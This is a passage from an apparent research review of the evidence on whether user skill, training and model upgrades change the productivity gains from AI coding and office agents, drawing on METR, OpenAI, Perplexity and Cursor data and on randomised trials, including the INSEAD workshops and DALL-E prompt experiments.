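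METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) comes closer to a like-for-like comparison. It covers 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR technical staff in January 2026. A model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR divided this by the time the person spent. This ratio ranged from about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another. Some people ran more agents at once, which may explain part of the range.

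These numbers are very rough. The researcher who ran the analysis regards them as a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain is much smaller. People who give agents work that nobody would otherwise have done also get high scores, because the estimate counts all the hours an engineer would have needed. Still, scores differed almost ninefold among seven technical people at one small organisation, who probably differ less in access and management than any two groups in OpenAI's comparison.

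### One person with two products

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI search company Perplexity, examined use of the agent built into the company's Comet browser. People who received Comet on its first day in July 2025 were twice as likely to use the agent as those who joined when it opened to everyone in October, and they made nine times as many requests to it. Use was also higher in richer and better-educated countries.

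The early group consisted of subscribers to a $200-a-month plan and people selected from a waiting list, so they were keen before they had any practice. By the end of the study, they had also had access to the browser for 15 weeks, while the October group had had it for less than three. If the ninefold figure counts all requests since each person joined, the extra time alone could explain a factor of five.

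*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026), a later Perplexity study, avoids the problem of comparing different people. It found 10,000 cases in which the same person had sent a nearly identical opening request to the company's search product and to Computer, its general-purpose agent. Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session, and the search product for 33 seconds. The user's skill was much the same both times, so the 48-fold difference in working time came almost entirely from the product. The differences in OpenAI's token counts may also come more from the choice of product than from skill.

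Computer required somewhat more of its users than search did. They typed a median of 652 characters per session, compared with 448. Computer paused for the user in 38% of sessions, most often to get approval for an action or to ask a clarifying question.

The study describes the choice between the two products with a simple model. A task of s steps costs the user

C = f + m × s,

where f is the fixed cost of specifying the task and reviewing the result, and m is the cost of each step. An agent has a higher f and a lower m than a chatbot. It is therefore the cheaper choice once a task has more steps than

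s* = (f_agent − f_chat) / (m_chat − m_agent).

User skill mostly affects f_agent. The study puts the time per step at 2.66 minutes with search, where the user does the work herself, and 0.46 minutes with the agent. Suppose that briefing the agent and reviewing its work takes a skilled user ten minutes longer than asking a chatbot would. The agent then saves her time on any task of five steps or more. If the extra time is 30 minutes for an unskilled user, she breaks even at about 14 steps. Many small jobs are therefore faster for her without the agent, but on a job of a hundred steps each user saves more than three hours.

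In this model, skill matters most for short tasks. The study's own estimates are consistent with this, with tasks taking an average of 269 minutes using search and 36 minutes using Computer. The second figure assumes that the user spends ten minutes on oversight, but she could spend 24 times as long and still finish sooner than with search.

However, the model assumes the agent finishes the task properly. Mollick's inequality accounts for failure, and by it a higher success rate is worth more on longer tasks. The 269 minutes are also an estimate. It assumes, for example, that a person needs 15 minutes to write a new file, and that she would take the same steps as the agent, though most people would find a shorter way or settle for less.

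Newcomers may also have to put in a lot of effort up front because they don't know what to ask for. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* reports an experiment in which 31 people tried typical office and personal tasks with two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. The participants were generally impressed, but what the agents could do often didn't match what users expected. This mismatch leads to failed attempts, and a newcomer might avoid most of them with a list of ten jobs that the agent does well.

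### How long it takes to catch up

The best record of late adopters catching up comes from departments at OpenAI. The company's average engineer had moved most of their AI use to Codex by December 2025, but in January legal and recruiting staff still generated almost none of their tokens with it. In late-adopting departments like these, Codex's share of tokens rose slowly to about 20% by early April, then to about 75% within a month.

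OpenAI was running training sessions and collecting feedback at the time, so the jump may show how quickly a determined employer can teach people to use an agent. If a lack of basic skill was holding the lawyers back, OpenAI fixed it in weeks, and forecasters who allow years for office workers to learn are allowing too much time. But the tools were also improving, management was pushing for the change, and colleagues in engineering had already worked out what Codex was good for. A law firm starting on its own would have none of that help.

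The measure can also rise without any gain in skill, because a lawyer who asks Codex the same questions she would have asked ChatGPT increases the share. The jump is therefore better evidence of how fast people change their habits than of how fast they become good at delegating.

Use can rise even faster without training. In July 2026 OpenAI released the model GPT-5.6 and, on the same day, merged Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app and introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for office workers. The Chinese financial journalist 董 reported in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that use of OpenAI's agents grew 2.5-fold in a week. Millions of people can't have become more skilled in seven days, so a better model and easier access must account for nearly all of that rise.

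About 8 million people a week were using the two products by mid-July, and about 20 million by 22 August, according to *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. So at least 60% of the August users were not weekly users in mid-July. With so many beginners arriving, average skill could fall even while every user's skill was rising.

The difficulty of the work people give agents is a better guide to delegation than the number of users. Johnston and colleagues used a model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request from a small sample of personal users. From December 2025 to May 2026, the share of users who sent at least one request in a month estimated at more than eight hours of human work rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. The share who sent at least one estimated at more than one hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

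Part of this increase may be due to people using Codex more, since someone who sends more requests is more likely to send at least one large one. If the chance of a request being worth eight hours had stayed the same, people would have had to send about 14 times as many requests to produce the whole rise. That seems too many, but a threefold or fourfold increase in use would explain a fair amount of it. The models also improved, so a request that would have been pointless in December may have been sensible in May.

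The estimates of length are also uncertain. Johnston and colleagues tested them on programming-contest problems, where they correlated at 0.65 with the fastest human solvers' times. Those problems take much less than a day's work, and OpenAI calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact". The estimates also measure what people asked for, and a novice can ask for a week's work in one sentence. Still, the rise shows that within five months many more users became willing to hand over large jobs.

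Sarkar's more recent work with Cursor, which Melas-Kyriazi summarises in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, estimates how long users take to adjust to a better model. The study covered developers at 500 companies between July 2025 and March 2026, a period that included the releases of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Messages per user rose by 44%. At first developers gave the better models more work of the kind they already delegated, and they started to delegate more complex tasks only after four to six weeks. Over the whole period, simple requests rose by 22% and complex ones by 68%.

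Sarkar attributes the delay to developers needing time to discover what the models could do and firms needing time to rearrange their work. Only the first is a matter of user skill, so these developers probably learned in six weeks or less. They were already using an agent at work, though, and an accountant who has never used one may take much longer.

The six-week lag recurs with each major model. If such models arrived every two months, developers would spend about three quarters of their time not yet making full use of the latest one. The economic effects would still be delayed by only about six weeks, which hardly matters to a forecast for 2030. But anyone who measured the gap between capability and use would usually find one, and might wrongly conclude that users weren't learning.

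### Tokens and value

The median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher 56 times as many. These increases don't measure how much more work people did, since switching from chat to agents raises the token count by itself. Staff with no usage limits also have little reason to keep an agent from trying something that probably won't work.

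OpenAI sells Codex and supplied all the data, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* when the study came out. The figures may well be accurate, but OpenAI chose to publish measures of activity, and nobody outside the company can check whether the lawyers' contracts got better or their cases closed sooner. Perplexity's study has a similar limitation, because it estimates the time people save, not the value of the finished work.

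Sarkar's earlier study of Cursor measured an outcome closer to value, the number of code changes that companies merged into their products. As RDEL describes it, he compared 24 organisations that had Cursor with eight that didn't. After Cursor made its agent the default way to generate code, the organisations that had it merged 39% more changes a week than the trend in the others would predict. Companies didn't have to undo a larger share of the changes, and Schulz adds that the changes were no smaller than before.

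The organisations already had Cursor, and the change was that its agent became the default. Before that, some of their developers had presumably not bothered with the agent or hadn't known about it. So a vendor may be able to close a large part of what looks like a skill gap by changing a default. Experienced developers did plan more often before generating code, a habit others could learn, but the study doesn't estimate how much of the 39% gain was due to planning. Merged code also has to be released before customers can use it, and Demirer and colleagues found that gains of this kind shrink considerably before release.

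## What field experiments show about skill and training

Researchers can test whether teaching people to use AI raises their output by choosing at random who gets a tool or a course. Usage records can't show this, because keen and able people tend to find the tools by themselves. In the best-known experiments, researchers gave out tools, and they mostly tested assistants that suggest an answer, not agents that carry out a task. These experiments are several model generations old, but they help explain when AI benefits weaker workers most and when it benefits stronger ones most.

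### Who gains when workers get AI

Most early studies found larger gains for beginners. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers. Productivity rose by 15% on average. Lobentanzer (2026) notes in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* that most of the gain went to less experienced and less skilled workers, while the most experienced gained less and sometimes did slightly worse work. The assistant also helped more with unusual problems, which even experienced workers have had little practice solving.

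In trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, those who received the coding assistant GitHub Copilot completed about 26% more tasks. This pooled figure is imprecise, and many developers who were offered Copilot didn't use it. Lobentanzer gives a range of 12.9% to 21.8% more pull requests a week for Microsoft alone, and 7.5% to 8.7% for Accenture. In another trial, freelancers with Copilot wrote a small web server 56% faster than those without it, and the less experienced ones benefited most.

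AI also narrowed the gap between people with more and less education. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults to solve a workplace-style business problem, some with an AI assistant and some without. Participants did better with AI, and those with less education gained much more. In a follow-up exercise without AI, the better educated were ahead again, so the assistant had not closed the gap in what participants could do alone.

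Other trials found the opposite. Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI business adviser. Owners who were already doing well benefited, while those who were struggling did worse with it than without it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond acknowledge in *Generative AI at work* that AI had limited or even negative effects in this trial. Esade's *Future of work* describes a university debating competition in which researchers gave randomly chosen students ChatGPT to help them prepare, which increased the inequality between debaters.

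### Why some tools narrow gaps and others widen them

The support workers hardly had to direct their assistant. It read the customer's question and proposed an answer, which the worker could send, edit or ignore. Suppose a novice solves 50% of customers' problems alone, an expert solves 80%, and the assistant's suggestions would solve 75%. A novice who sends every suggestion rises to 75%. An expert who already knows most of the answers stays at about 80%, so the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to about five.

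The Kenyan adviser, by contrast, helped only when the owner asked it something. She had to decide which problem to raise, describe her business and judge whether the advice suited it. Suppose good advice could add $100 a week to the profits of either of two shops. An owner who asks about the right problem and rejects unsuitable ideas might gain $80, while one who asks vague questions gains $20. This widens the gap between the shops by $60 if the first owner's was already more profitable, but helps her catch up if it was less profitable. An owner who follows bad advice can also lose money, which may partly explain why struggling businesses did worse.

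So a tool that people have to direct widens the gap between strong and weak workers only if the strong ones are also better at directing it, and they may not be. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 179 students at Texas A&M University spent three days learning how language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except language models. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% on the final exam, and the other group averaged 48%. Students with better grades or more prior knowledge gained no more from ChatGPT than others did. Students who were better at prompting it and filtering its answers did gain more, and beginners with this skill gained the most.

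That is some of the most direct evidence that skill with AI matters separately from domain expertise, but it is weak. Anand and Idan are inconsistent about how they measured the skill: they list it among the things students rated for themselves before the trial, but later write that they inferred it from behaviour and never asked students to rate it. The exam was also about language models, so students who had used them a lot had an advantage in both studying and answering the questions. Finally, 20 students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, compared with only nine from the group with it.

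Agents resemble both the support assistant and the Kenyan adviser. When the sales manager asks for an updated report, the agent supplies expert work, such as a correct formula she may not know how to write. But it doesn't help with jobs she never thinks to delegate. Agents may therefore even out results on any given task while leaving large differences in how many tasks people delegate.

A tool's effect on the gap between workers can also reverse as the tool improves. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) models workers who either do each task themselves or delegate it to a machine. In many of its cases, inequality first falls and then rises as the machine improves. In an invented example, a report earns points for its calculations and its explanations. An analyst scores 10 for calculations and 2 for explanations, a total of 12. A salesperson scores 2 and 9, a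 total of 11. An AI that scores 3 for calculations raises the salesperson's total to 12, which closes the gap. An AI that scores 10 raises it to 19, while the analyst's total stays at 12. If the analyst had been better at both parts, an AI that got better at calculations would only have narrowed the gap.

Most trials can't detect such a reversal because they give everybody the same task. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, points out that junior and senior staff do different work. For example, a new lawyer drafts memos, while a partner looks after clients. If both draft a memo in an experiment, the new lawyer will probably gain more from AI, but that is little evidence of how AI will affect the partner's own work. Trials with fixed tasks also can't measure skill at choosing what to delegate.

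### METR's trials with experienced programmers

METR's 2025 trial is the best-known case of able people losing time with AI. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed that AI had reduced their time by 20%. Lobentanzer attributes the loss to the time they spent reviewing, debugging and integrating the AI's code. In Mollick's inequality, this means that c was larger than pT.

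Critics blamed inexperience with the tools. Almost half of the developers had never used Cursor, the AI code editor that most of them worked with, and the one person with more than 50 hours of practice in it did get faster. But one developer's result is weak evidence, since that person may have had tasks that suited AI. Nearly all of the developers had already used chatbots for programming, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of using Cursor. If inexperience was the cause, dozens of hours of practice on real work were not enough to overcome it. That would fit the usage logs, in which people who had used a chatbot for longer hardly improved.

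METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks with AI took the original developers 18% less time than tasks without it, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The difference between the groups can't be attributed to practice, because the intervals overlap, the new developers came from different projects, and they may have practised just as much outside the trial. The change in the original group's results since the first trial can't be attributed to skill either, because the models had also improved.

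METR believes the true gain was larger than these figures, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One described leaving out tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put off some developers as well. The trial therefore lost some of the most active users, whose results would have been the best evidence of what a skilled user can achieve.

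The blogger TFD used the same data to look for differences between developers and between tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted, before METR assigned them, would be much shorter with AI. So developers could tell, to some extent, which tasks were worth delegating. The developer who gained most had an estimated speed-up of 25%. The estimates varied much less than those for METR's own staff, which had an almost ninefold range, perhaps because the staff's transcripts included work that nobody would have done by hand, and perhaps because the heaviest users had left the trial.

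People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's staff, who knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their own speed, gave lower answers than any other group. Lobentanzer describes a similar problem in a study of 252 physicians who used software that drafts their notes. Although 86.5% thought they were spending less time on documentation, their impressions had no overall relationship with the time they actually saved. Trials of training that rely only on participants' own reports of whether they work faster therefore provide little useful evidence.

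### Showing start-ups where to use AI

The most important training experiment so far is *Mapping AI into Production*, which Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning published in March 2026. They ran it within an online programme for start-ups at INSEAD, a business school, and analysed 515 firms with a median team of four people. The training did not cover prompting or scaffolding.

Every firm received about $25,000 worth of AI credits and tools and could attend three hours of technical training a week, which covered building prototypes quickly, setting up agent workflows and choosing what information to give a model. According to Buteau's summary of the paper, the only planned difference was in a separate one-hour weekly workshop. The 260 control firms learned general business methods there, such as describing their ideal customer, while the 255 treated firms studied start-ups that had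 reorganised their work around AI.

Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* describes some of these cases. FazeShift collects payments for other companies. This used to take eight steps, in which clerks moved data between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. FazeShift had AI do the whole sequence and pass only the exceptions to a person, rather than just help a clerk write reminders faster. At Ryz Labs, the founder writes one description of a product and gives it to several coding tools at once, so customers can try competing versions.

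The workshops addressed what Kim and colleagues call the mapping problem, the difficulty of finding where and how AI creates value in a firm's production process. People tend to look for uses of AI close to what they already do. Someone who writes emails all day will think of having AI write emails, even if the firm loses far more time on invoices.

| Outcome | Treated firms compared with control firms | Status in the registered plan |
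|---|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 8.8 against 6.1, or 44% more | Primary |
| Firms that won paying customers | 11 percentage points, or 18%, more | Part of a primary index |
| Tasks completed | 12% more | Secondary |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high | Secondary |
| Outside capital sought | 39.5%, or about $220,000, less | Secondary |
| Demand for labour | No change | Secondary |

Both groups used AI about equally for research, writing and drafting sales messages. The treated firms' additional uses were mainly in developing products and planning strategy. These firms also completed more internal work, such as building software and financial models, but held no more meetings with customers or investors. This makes it less likely that the workshops simply made founders more energetic, because energetic founders would probably have done more of everything.

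### How far to trust the revenue figure

Random assignment makes it likely that the workshops caused these differences, but some results are firmer than others. Kim, Kim and Koning (2025), in *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, registered their plan before the results were in. They named three primary outcomes: the number of uses, an index of progress (launching a product, having customers, earning revenue and raising investment), and survival six months after the programme. Revenue on its own was one of many secondary outcomes, and the more outcomes researchers measure, the more likely one is to look impressive by chance. A paper from March 2026 came out too early to include the six-month survival results.

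Kim and colleagues found that the gains in revenue and investment were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so the near doubling of average revenue doesn't describe a typical firm. In a hypothetical control group, the top tenth of firms earn $20,000 each and the rest earn $1,000 each. If the top tenth earned about $46,000 each instead, and the rest still earned $1,000, average revenue would be 1.9 times as high. With about 255 firms in each group, that difference would come from about 25 companies, and a few lucky contracts could change it a lot.

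The commentary *The Mapping Problem*, which its author drafted partly with AI, cites a chart in the paper's appendix in which 48.1% of control firms and 46.6% of treated firms had revenue. If the chart refers to the end of the programme, the workshops didn't help more firms start earning, and the higher total revenue came from firms earning more. This is hard to reconcile with the 11-point increase in the share of firms with paying customers, unless many of those customers had yet to pay.

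Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, also quotes the paper's estimate that each additional use of AI led to 0.85 more completed tasks and about 26% more revenue. These figures are not separate evidence, because the calculation divides the workshops' total effect among the additional uses. Treated firms found 2.7 additional uses, and a 26% increase compounded 2.7 times multiplies revenue by 1.87, which is nearly the whole difference in revenue. The calculation assumes that the workshops helped only by leading firms to find more uses. If they also gave founders a better idea of what to sell, each use raised revenue by less than 26%.

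The customer result looks more reliable, since one large contract can't change it much. The number of uses also looks more reliable, although founders who have just heard that AI belongs everywhere in the firm may report more uses than others would. Two people independently checked each reported use and removed duplicates. Buteau puts attrition at only 1.6%, balanced between the groups. Neither the checks nor the low attrition shows whether the work was good, and *The Mapping Problem* criticizes the study for not measuring errors. One founder had replaced an expert on clinical trials with an agent, and nobody could check whether it got the rules right. Such a mistake might not have surfaced during the ten-week study.

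### Individual skill or knowledge about the firm

The trial can't show whether a lack of technical skill holds firms back, because all 515 firms could attend three hours of technical training a week and there was no untrained group for comparison. The workshops might have achieved nothing for founders who couldn't set up an agent. Nielsen nevertheless writes that the main constraint was not prompting or coding skill, and *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, makes a similar claim. The trial does show that people with good tools and technical training can still lack something valuable, and that others can teach it to them.

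This missing knowledge is partly a user skill as defined here, because delegation includes choosing what work to give an agent. In the accounting identity, the workshops increased the amount of work delegated. The gain from each additional use was probably modest, since 44% more uses went with only 12% more completed tasks. Founders without a technical background gained about as much as those with one, and firms that were ahead at the start gained no more than the others.

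But a founder with three colleagues is both the user and, in effect, the organisation. If she learns how FazeShift automated payment collection, she can rebuild her own process that week. The sales manager from the earlier example might attend the same workshop and have the same idea, but the finance department owns the invoices, and she has no authority over it. Training her would give the firm more good ideas without increasing its output. The trial therefore supports both the view that users lack skill and the view that organisations set the pace of adoption, which are hardest to tell apart in a start-up.

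A large company could test whether individual knowledge or the authority to change the work matters more by giving the same workshops to ordinary staff in some departments and to the heads of others. If output rose only where the heads had attended, authority would matter more. Until somebody tries this, forecasters should not assume that a bank or a hospital would see the same 1.9-fold gain in revenue.

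### Trials that taught people how to use AI

Trials of more ordinary training have had mixed results. Farach, Cambon and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, ran the best one with employees, a training day for 388 staff at the clothing retailer Gap (*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, 2026). All 388 had Microsoft's assistant Copilot.

In the first exercise, pairs had half an hour to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the business. Half the pairs worked however they liked. The others had to meet on a video call, talk the plan through, and have Copilot write a draft from the transcript. Plans from the pairs who had to use this method averaged 10.7 out of 22, compared with 15.6 for the pairs who chose how to work. Of the 97 pairs assigned the method, 71 handed in a plan, compared with 93 of the 97 other pairs.

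The comparison has flaws. The pairs with the method worked in the afternoon and the others in the morning, and the model that graded the plans gave longer ones higher scores. Length accounted for about a third of the difference. Farach and colleagues calculate that time of day could explain the whole difference only if its effect were about three times the largest that psychologists have documented. A simpler explanation for the difference is that many pairs couldn't carry out the method. Of the 62 that handed in a plan and said how they had worked, 23 had been unable to meet. A company that requires its staff to use AI in one particular way can easily do worse than one that leaves the choice to them.

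The second exercise tested training more directly. One group learned Copilot's features and some basic prompting. The other learned to treat it as a "thought partner" and practised refining a request over several rounds. Each person then wrote a response to staff and customers worried about AI. The second group averaged 18.1 out of 20 and the first 17.3, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.22). More of the second group got full marks, 77% compared with 62%, but Farach and colleagues chose this measure after seeing that most scores were at the maximum. More than half of the second group and over a third of the first handed in nothing. Allowing for these missing responses, the true effect on the share getting full marks could be anything from a fall of 10 percentage points to a rise of 31.

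This is a null result on the planned outcome. It suggests that the style of a short course matters little, at least on a task so easy that two thirds of the answers got full marks. Human graders were much stricter, giving an average of 11.8, so a harder test might have revealed a difference. The result doesn't show that training is useless, because both groups received some.

Students have responded better to guidance. In *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), construction-engineering students who used AI with a prompting framework scored 18.9 on a test. Those who used AI without guidance scored 15.7, barely more than the 15.4 scored by those without AI. The framework helped with explanation and reasoning but not with recalling facts.

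Anand and Idan gave some of their beginners a list of topics to study in order. These students averaged 45% in the exam, compared with 38% for beginners who had ChatGPT but no list, though the difference was only weakly significant. The list helped most where skill with AI was low, and brought the scores closer together. Making beginners study for four hours a day instead of three had no effect. Anand and Idan recommend that firms offer short courses in using AI, but they didn't test one. Their result is better evidence for handing out a good checklist, which takes less time than a short course.

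*Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a programming course in which brief instruction improved how students asked AI for help with learning. Employers would also want to know whether the finished work improved, but learning trials can't show this, because their tests measure what students remember or understand.

Employers often measure even less. *When Less Is More* (2026) describes a company that opened an AI assistant to all its staff in March 2025. By the end of the month, 14.8% of employees had tried it. The company then required each person to send 200 queries, and by the end of April 46% had tried it. Such a rule costs an employer almost nothing and can get people to try a tool, but an employee can send 200 queries without delegating any useful work.

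A much larger trial may share this weakness. *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro, 2026) registered an experiment with about 10,000 employees of a large European bank, in partnership with the Spanish bank BBVA and OpenAI. The researchers planned to divide staff at random into four groups, which would get a short training session, emails encouraging them to use AI, both or neither. This design is much better than comparing keen users with reluctant ones, and it includes an untrained group. But the primary outcome is how many messages each employee sends to OpenAI's tools. If training doubled that number, the bank would still not know whether anybody had done more work. The secondary outcomes are more useful, since they include the use of agents such as Codex and whether employees still use the tools after five to eight weeks.

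Surveys suggest that training at work helps. Fortune (2025) reported on a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, in which workers gained more from AI when their employers encouraged its use and trained them. But the encouragement and training weren't assigned at random. A company that organises AI training may also have better managers and software, and its staff might have gained more even without it.

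### How cheaply the skill can be taught

If short training works at all, it quickly saves as much time as it takes. Citi requires the 180,000 employees who have its AI tools to take a half-hour module on writing prompts, according to Semafor's *Behind Microsoft’s efforts to push AI adoption*. That comes to 90,000 hours, or about 45 years of full-time work, which the bank recovers if the module saves each person half an hour. After a week-long boot camp, someone who saved an extra hour a week would need about 40 weeks to make up the time, and several better models would have come out by then.

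The start-up workshops were much closer to the module than to the boot camp. They ran for an hour a week, and the registered plan set the teaching period as 9 September to 17 October 2025, for a total of about six hours. The control group spent the same time in its own workshops, so the comparison is fair. Preparing good case studies takes longer, but a teacher can reuse them with every group. The six hours also exclude the time founders needed to rebuild their processes afterwards.

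So people can learn what to use AI for in less than a day, if they know their business and have the authority to change it. OpenAI's late-adopting departments switched to Codex quickly, which suggests the same. The evidence on prompting is more limited and comes mainly from students, but half an hour and a checklist may be enough to gain much of the benefit. Not everyone needs to learn scaffolding, since colleagues can share instruction packages.

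Checking is harder to teach because much of it depends on domain expertise, which using AI doesn't necessarily build. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates write an essay on an unfamiliar topic, with or without AI, and tested them immediately and again a week later. Students who used AI as a tutor kept their gains, but those who had it write for them did not. An office worker who delegates every report may likewise become quick at briefing the agent but learn little about the accounts she is supposed to check, and a half-day course won't make up for that.

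## Whether better models make the user's skill matter less

A checklist or a half-hour course is cheap, but a firm gains little from it if the next model does just as well for people who had neither. Jahani, Manning and colleagues provide the most direct evidence in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, published in *Information Systems Research*. They randomly assigned people an older or a newer model, then ran the prompts written for the older model on the newer one.

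### A formula for skill and model quality

Jahani and colleagues start with a formula for the quality of a result, on a scale from 0 to 1:

Q = 1 − exp(−θsx).

Here θ is the model's capacity to turn a prompt into a good result, s is the user's skill at prompting, and x is the effort she spends on writing and refining prompts. Each further unit of effort helps less than the one before, and no amount of it takes quality above 1. Effort costs k per unit, so the user chooses x to make Q − kx as large as possible. She stops when one more unit would add only k to quality, that is, when θs × exp(−θsx) = k. Her best effort and the quality she reaches are therefore

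x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs) and Q* = 1 − k/(θs).

Suppose that k is 0.05, that one user has a skill of 0.4 and another 0.8, and that an upgrade doubles θ from 0.5 to 1.

| User and model | θs | Best effort | Quality | Quality minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilled, old model | 0.2 | 6.9 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| More skilled, old model | 0.4 | 5.2 | 0.875 | 0.62 |
| Less skilled, new model | 0.4 | 5.2 | 0.875 | 0.62 |
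| More skilled, new model | 0.8 | 3.5 | 0.9375 | 0.76 |

The upgrade halves the gap in quality, from 0.125 to 0.0625, and brings the less skilled user up to the more skilled user's previous level. Skill and model quality are substitutes here, by the inequality that defined complements earlier. But skill also saves time, and after effort is subtracted, the gap shrinks by only about 30%.

The halving also depends on measuring quality rather than errors. Each user falls short of perfection by k/(θs), so the less skilled user's shortfall is twice the other's both before the upgrade (25% against 12.5%) and after it (12.5% against 6.25%). If a firm lost a customer with every mistake, the less skilled user would still lose it twice as many customers as the other after the upgrade. Jahani and colleagues acknowledge that a formula with a different shape could give different results.

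### Why a better model can call for less effort

Jahani and colleagues divide the gain from an upgrade into two parts. The model effect is the gain from giving the same prompts to the new model. The prompting effect is the further change in results when users change their prompts, and in this formula it usually isn't positive.

The user's optimal effort rises with θ only while θs is below e × k, where e is about 2.718. If k is 0.05, that threshold is 0.136. When θs is below 0.05, the model is so weak that the user makes no effort. Between 0.05 and 0.136, a better model makes careful prompting worthwhile, and a user whose θs goes from 0.06 to 0.12 should raise her effort from 3.0 to 7.3. Above 0.136, her optimal effort falls as the model improves.

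Both users in the table are above the threshold. If the less skilled user kept her old effort of 6.9 with the new model, she would reach a quality of 0.9375. Instead, she cuts her effort to 5.2 and reaches 0.875. The model effect is therefore 0.1875 and the prompting effect is −0.0625, for a total gain of 0.125. The time she saves is worth more to her than the quality she gives up.

In an earlier draft, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) wrote that the optimal amount of effort for a user increases as the model improves. In the published version, they say only that it may change. In both versions, they assume that effort is a small burden on users. The smaller the burden, the lower the threshold above which users should put less effort into their prompts when the model improves. Their assumption therefore implies that nearly everyone should put in less, but the people in their experiments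 put in more.

### Old prompts on a new model

The two experiments had 3,750 participants in all. Each person used OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with the language model GPT-4 silently rewriting every prompt. Participants had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, and those whose best image was in the top fifth earned $12 instead of $4.

In December 2023, 1,893 people tried to copy one of 15 pictures as closely as they could, and software scored the resemblance. In the summer of 2025, another 1,857 people designed a logo from a short brief, such as one for a family brewery in Vermont that called for a pine tree, hops and barley. A small language model judged the logos through almost 21 million pairwise comparisons.

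Jahani and colleagues then ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. Because the prompts were the same, any improvement over DALL-E 2's images is the model effect. The prompting effect is any remaining shortfall compared with people who had used DALL-E 3 from the start, since they had the same model but wrote different prompts.

| Result | Copying a picture | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
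| Gain from DALL-E 3, in standard deviations | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Share due to the model | 51% | 93% |
| Share due to changed prompts | 48% | 7% |
| Effect of automatic rewriting on the gain | 58% smaller | 3% larger (may be chance) |

People using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts about a quarter longer in both tasks, but the longer prompts clearly helped only when people were copying a picture. Someone copying a picture can always describe another detail of it, whereas adding detail to a logo prompt may only replace one acceptable logo with another.

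The prompts written for DALL-E 3 did no better than the others on DALL-E 2. The formula fails to predict the positive prompting effect because it has a single quantity for effort, which helps with any model, whereas these users learned to include details that only the newer model could draw. After an upgrade, a user's existing skill may therefore matter less, and learning what the new model can do may matter more.

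The 48% figure is very rough. If we take the total gain as exact, the reported p-value of 0.024 implies that changed prompts could account for between about 6% and 90% of it. The same calculation for logos gives a range from slightly below zero to about 16%. We can conclude fairly safely that changed prompts mattered little for logos, but not that they supplied half the gain in copying.

The upgrade also narrowed the spread of results. In copying, the gain was about 0.021 points of similarity at the 10th percentile of results and 0.012 at the 90th. In logo design, it was about twice as large at the 10th percentile as at the 90th. The model effect accounts for most of this narrowing. The narrowing fits the formula, but it is only indirect evidence that unskilled users gained most, because an image can score low through bad luck as well as lack of skill.

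### Rewriting without knowing the goal

GPT-4's rewriting of participants' prompts removed more than half of DALL-E 3's advantage in copying pictures, even though GPT-4 surely wrote more fluently than most participants. The rewrites often added details or changed the meaning, probably because GPT-4 was given each participant's words but not the picture she was trying to copy.

A side experiment in the earlier draft supports this explanation. Jahani and colleagues showed the target pictures to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images, and asked it to write the prompts. Its prompts averaged a similarity of 0.94 on the picture easiest to copy, compared with 0.89 for the participants. It scored at least 0.73 on the picture participants found hardest, compared with their 0.67. The comparison is a little unfair to the participants because their averages include their first attempts.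 Still, it suggests that software can take over the wording of a prompt once it is given the goal.

An office agent told only to "update the report" has to add details of its own, as GPT-4 did. Last month's approved report would show it the intended result, as a target picture would, and giving the agent access to that report may help more than any better wording of the request.

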